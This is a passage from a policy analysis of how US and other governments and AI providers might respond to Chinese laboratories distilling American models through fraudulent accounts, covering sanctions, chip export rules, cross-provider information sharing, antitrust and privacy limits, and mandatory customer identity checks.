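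Just Security proposes starting with listings, then sanctioning individual researchers and account sellers, and blocking whole companies only if they continue. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens US security or foreign policy. Stronger sanctions would do more damage to the laboratories, but also to American firms that have built products on their models. China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before.

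The administration has not applied consistent pressure. Licensing records described by Lau and colleagues show that the Commerce Department had approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba by May 11. According to Anthropic, Alibaba was then three weeks into a large campaign against Claude. As of May, none of the chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped.

*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), which the House Select Committee on China published with the House Homeland Security Committee on November 20, focuses more on demand for Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, its 12 recommendations include banning the models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Other recommendations come under headings on sharing threat information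 and penalizing illicit extraction.

A federal ban would reduce the market for a distilled model, but it would not close any fraudulent accounts. It would also leave much private use unaffected. The committees found that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, and that Anysphere built its main coding model on one from Moonshot.

### Export controls on chips and on models

November's export rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This limit applies across linked data centres. Some operators that already serve such companies must get permission by February 17, 2027, according to Feng.

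Published descriptions of the rule cover chips, servers and data centres but mention no restriction on model outputs, so collecting Claude's answers through false accounts appears to fall outside it. The rule could still affect distillation, because a laboratory needs computing power to train on the answers it collects. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. But a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that scarce chips also make reusable answers from American models more attractive.

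The government restricted access to a model itself only once, and briefly. Within days of Fable 5's launch in June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States and abroad, citing cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. The order kept practically everyone off the models, partly because a payment card or network address doesn't reveal a customer's nationality. A narrower order would require the provider to know far more about its users.

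### China's position and European law

At the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation, while US officials warned that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The two governments may find it easier to agree about fraudulent accounts. Transfer stations are already illegal in China, and Beijing has its own reason to worry about companies that forward military and police data to an American provider. Beijing could act against the stations and these companies without conceding that distillation is wrong.

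The European Union doesn't appear to have a rule aimed at distillation. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) links the dispute to the EU's trade secrets directive and its Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. The directive generally allows people to study a product they hold lawfully unless they have validly agreed not to. A European court would therefore have to examine both the provider's terms and how the operator got access.

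### Sharing between companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The most useful information to share would be technical signs of an intrusion, the features that identify a network of fraudulent accounts, and new evasion techniques. Public reports don't specify which of these the companies exchange.

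Each provider sees only its own part of a campaign. When Zhipu switched some of its work to another company's model, Anthropic could see that traffic on Claude had fallen but not how much had moved. If four providers each allow three accounts per payment card, an operator could open 12 accounts with one card without exceeding any limit. The providers would find all 12 if they compared cards.

As with rejected passports, providers could compare scrambled codes made from card numbers with a secret key, rather than the numbers themselves. Even a correct match might point to a legitimate customer, such as a freelancer who uses one card to compare four models for clients. If every provider banned whoever another had flagged, one mistake could cut that person off from most leading models. A shared indicator should lead to a closer look, and each provider should decide for itself what to do.

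Independent decisions also reduce the legal risk. Competition law makes rivals cautious about exchanging information, and an agreement between them to refuse certain customers would be much harder to defend than a warning about a fraudulent card. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security data would probably be lawful. But Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting such sharing. Company lawyers are likely to remain cautious without official guidance.

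Such guidance has a precedent in a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing about cyber threats. Congress wrote an exemption into law the following year. The exemption was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A bipartisan bill, announced by Rep. George Whitesides' office in *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, would let model developers share information about AI security threats, including distillation, and coordinate their responses.

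Privacy law limits what companies can include in a warning. The 2015 law required them to remove personal information not directly related to the threat. Under European data-protection law, fraud prevention is a legitimate reason to use personal data, but only as far as necessary. Providers can usually stay within these limits by sharing infrastructure details and scrambled identifiers, but not prompts. Prompts would be especially risky to share, since some that Moonshot forwarded contained its customers' passwords.

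Government agencies can add information that no provider has, such as intelligence on who owns a shell company. H.R. 8283 would create a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to report to the government. The channel would be useful to providers only if information moved quickly in both directions, because a reseller can replace its accounts within hours.

### Mandatory customer checks

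In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. It doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, though the identity checks were based on an earlier order. The proposal covered services on which customers run their own software, so it probably wouldn't have applied to an ordinary API account.

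Chip export rules have since begun to require customer checks. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires companies receiving certain chips in China to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Such investigations are practical for a business with a few dozen large clients, but a model provider has millions of accounts, most of which use too little to justify the same scrutiny.

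The best argument for requiring identity documents by law is that operators of fraudulent accounts look for the route with the weakest checks. If only one provider demands documents, some honest customers will leave and the operators will move to a competitor. A common rule would remove that provider's disadvantage and also cover aggregators. However, it would not stop operators from recruiting other people to verify accounts for them, and a badly designed rule would create many new stores of passport images.

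A sensible law would apply to commercial resellers and to customers whose linked accounts together exceed a high level of use. It would require providers to record who ultimately owns those customers, limit how long they keep identity documents, and accept other proof from people without standard identification. Regulators could test the rule on resellers first. They would then need to measure whether campaigns shrank across all providers.
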